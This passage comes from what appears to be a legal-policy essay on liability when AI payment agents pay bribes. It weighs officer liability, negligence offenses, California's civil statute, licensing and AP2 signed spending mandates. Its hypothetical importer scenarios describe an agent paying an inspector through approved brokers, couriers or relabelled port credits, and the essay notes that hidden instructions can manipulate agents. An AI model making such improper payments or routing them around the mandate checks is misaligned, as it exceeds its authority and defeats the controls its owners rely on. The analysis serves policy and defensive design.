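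Supporters of a strict offense could reply that it would be simple to prove and would stop companies from using policies that exist only on paper as a defense. But it would eventually expose almost every large user of AI payment agents to conviction, including the most careful, because they make so many payments. An agent a hundred times safer than the importer's would still make about one improper payment every five years at the same volume.

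### Responsible corporate officers

In a narrow field, US courts can already convict managers of offenses they did not know about. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the head of a company that repackaged drugs and shipped some that were adulterated or misbranded, because he had a responsible share in the business that broke the law.

*United States v. Park* (1975) concerned the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats in its Baltimore warehouse and warned him by letter. He relied on subordinates to fix the problem, and a later inspection found rodents again. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction and $250 fine, holding that a manager can be guilty if they had the authority and responsibility to prevent or promptly correct a violation and failed to do so. A manager who was powerless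 to prevent the violation has a defense.

If Congress extended this rule to bribes paid by software, it would suit version B well, because the head of logistics received a warning, had the power to add a check on recipients, and released the agent without adding it. The rule could cover version C only if Congress also made the payment to the port's system a violation.

Due process limits Congress's power to impose vicarious criminal liability. Peterson and Nolette cite a federal appeals court that held that a person cannot be imprisoned merely for having a "responsible relation" to the wrongdoer. An Iowa court would allow vicarious criminal liability only if the penalty is slight, the conviction carries no damaging stigma and the defendant was at least negligent. A bribery conviction carries a heavy stigma, so Congress would do better to create a minor offense of failing to control an agent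 with payment authority. Even a modest fine could change a manager's behavior, because the manager would have to pay it personally.

### Negligence and civil claims

Peterson and Nolette suggest extending the responsible-officer rule to AI agents, among other reforms. They expect civil cases to come first, and in those a company might be liable for negligently training an agent or giving it too few guardrails. Some civil statutes double or triple the damages, which could deter companies even without a criminal conviction.

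They also suggest that legislatures could lower the required state of mind for some crimes to negligence or gross negligence, or remove the requirement altogether. Given the test results, a negligence offense would probably cover version B. It would cover version C only if legislators also changed the rule that the recipient must be an official.

A lower standard for all bribery would be too broad, because it could convict a traveler who should have realized that an officer was keeping a "visa fee" for himself. Legislators could limit the offense to payments that software makes without human approval. Companies would then face a stricter rule for software than for clerks, but they chose to remove the human whose knowledge the ordinary law depends on.

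### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, the rule against blaming an AI system's autonomy, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Baker Botts.

Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that courts might read an early version of California's AB 316 as excluding all evidence about an AI system. The final text expressly allows defendants to raise other defenses and present evidence that someone else was at fault. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) explains that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claims.

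The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) makes clear that the statute covers only civil actions, so it does not supply the missing intent in version B or C. Extending it to criminal trials would not help much, because removing a defense does not prove an element of the crime. The importer could still deny that any person intended a bribe, without blaming the software.

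The statute could still help the farmers with infected orchards if they sued in California, because the importer could not defend itself by arguing that its agent had acted on its own.

### Licensing or registering agents that pay

A government could require companies to get a license before giving an AI agent authority to make payments. The licensing agency could apply a standard that O'Keefe et al. (2025) defend, although they do not propose such a license. They argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, should be designed to comply rigorously with a broad set of laws, including core parts of criminal law. In their view, an agent should be loyal to the person it works for only within those limits.

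For version B, the agency could test whether the agent pays when a shipment is stuck and an official hints at a bribe. For version C, it could test the port's system, the kind of government use of AI that concerns O'Keefe et al. If that system refused unlawful credits, it would not matter what the importer's agent offered. Running an unlicensed agent would also be easy to prove, since it would not require examining anyone's state of mind.

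A license could protect a bad agent. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, proposed a rebuttable presumption against liability for AI systems that an approved private body had certified. The importer's agent behaved properly in 99.9% of its tests and might have passed a general exam. An agency could reduce this risk by concentrating its tests on stopped shipments and giving license holders no protection from liability.

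Registration would be cheaper, because a company would only have to list each agent and name the person responsible for it. That would help investigators after a bribe, but it would not block the payment.

### How a signed spending mandate works

Payment companies want to know which agent is paying and what its owner allowed. PYMNTS's *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent* (2026) reports that ways of checking this have lagged behind interest in the technology. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in 2025, is one current attempt to provide such checks. Google has since contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for secure sign-in and is now developing specifications for agent payments.

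AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes a process for purchases when no human is present. Applied to the importer, it would work like this:

1. The agent drafts a mandate that lists whom it may pay, how much it may spend on each purchase and in total, and what it may buy.
2. A manager reviews the draft on a screen that runs ordinary code rather than an AI model, and confirms their identity. The system then signs the mandate cryptographically, so that anyone can detect a later change.
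3. The agent agrees on a purchase, and the seller signs a bill with the items and the price.
4. The agent fills in a final mandate with the recipient and the amount, and signs it with its own digital key.
5. The company that holds the importer's payment details checks the signatures and compares the recipient and amount with the manager's limits. If they match, it releases a payment token.
6. The seller checks the items, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this bill. Both return signed receipts.

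The key in step 4 identifies the agent. The manager's mandate names that key, so another agent cannot use the mandate. The signature from step 2 links the agent's authority to the manager's approval. AP2's *Agent Authorization* lets the checking companies rely either on a credential that an outside issuer gave the user or on the agent's provider.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* assumes that nobody can fully prevent outsiders from manipulating an agent with hidden instructions, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker and requires ordinary code to carry out the checks. If that code does not recognize one of the limits, the payment fails, and the agent may have to go back to a human for approval.

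Card companies are working on similar records. EMVCo, which manages technical standards for card payments, plans a service for storing and retrieving records of what a consumer authorized, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). EMVCo may also develop ways to identify agents.

### Which payments the controls would stop

If the manager's list contained only approved companies, the agent would get no token to pay the inspector in version B or a broker it had just found. A manager who added the inspector to the list would leave a signed record, which could be strong evidence of intent.

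In version A, a $4,800 payment to an approved broker for "customs handling" would pass every check, because the broker is on the list, the amount is below the limit, and the item is permitted. The mandate records the recipient's name and identification number but has no field for people the recipient might pay afterward. The checks also don't cover the broker's message about the inspector. If half of the importer's 20 improper payments a year were made through approved brokers, the checks would miss those ten.

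In version C the port authority would probably be on the list, so the mandate would also have to limit the items to published port charges. Even then, the port's system could label the credit as a storage fee, because the port issues its own bills.

Developers can add limits to AP2 if they define a test that a computer can run. One such limit could require brokers to sign a statement that no official will receive any part of their fee. A dishonest broker would sign it and still get paid, but prosecutors would then have a false statement from an identifiable person.

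Bribes could also move to other channels. AP2 began with cards and similar payment methods, and an inspector is more likely to want a bank transfer or cash. The importer can prevent bank transfers by giving the agent no way to pay outside AP2. Cash is harder to control, because the agent could pay an approved courier who hands money to the inspector.

### The options compared

| Proposal | Who bears liability | What must be proved | Version B | Version C |
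|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slabe's offense | Company that developed and deployed the AI | Harm above a threshold | Only if the harm is large enough | Only if the harm is large enough |
| Associated-person amendment | Company using the agent | A payment that would be a bribe if a human had made it | Yes | Doubtful |
| Weil's strict liability | Mainly the model's developer | Harm to the plaintiff that the AI caused | Only if someone suffered a loss | Only if someone suffered a loss |
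| Civil penalty | Company using the agent | A payment for an official decision | Yes | With broader wording |
| Responsible-officer offense | Manager | Power to prevent the violation, and failure to do so | Yes | With broader wording |
| Negligence offense | Company or manager | An improper payment and carelessness | Yes | With broader wording |
| California's statute | Whoever is liable under existing civil law | Every element of the existing claim | Adds no criminal liability | Adds no criminal liability |
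| Licensing | Company without a valid license | No license, or a breach of its terms | If tests catch the problem | If tests cover the port's system |
| Payment controls | Nobody new | Nothing, since they work before payment | Stops it if the inspector is not on the list | Stops it only if the mandate limits the items |

The associated-person amendment and the payment controls would work well together. A manager who sets an agent's limits has a reason to keep them loose, because each refused payment could delay a shipment. If the importer also had to prove that it had adequate procedures whenever its software paid an official, it would have a reason to accept some delay in order to keep a short list of recipients and a file of signed mandates.
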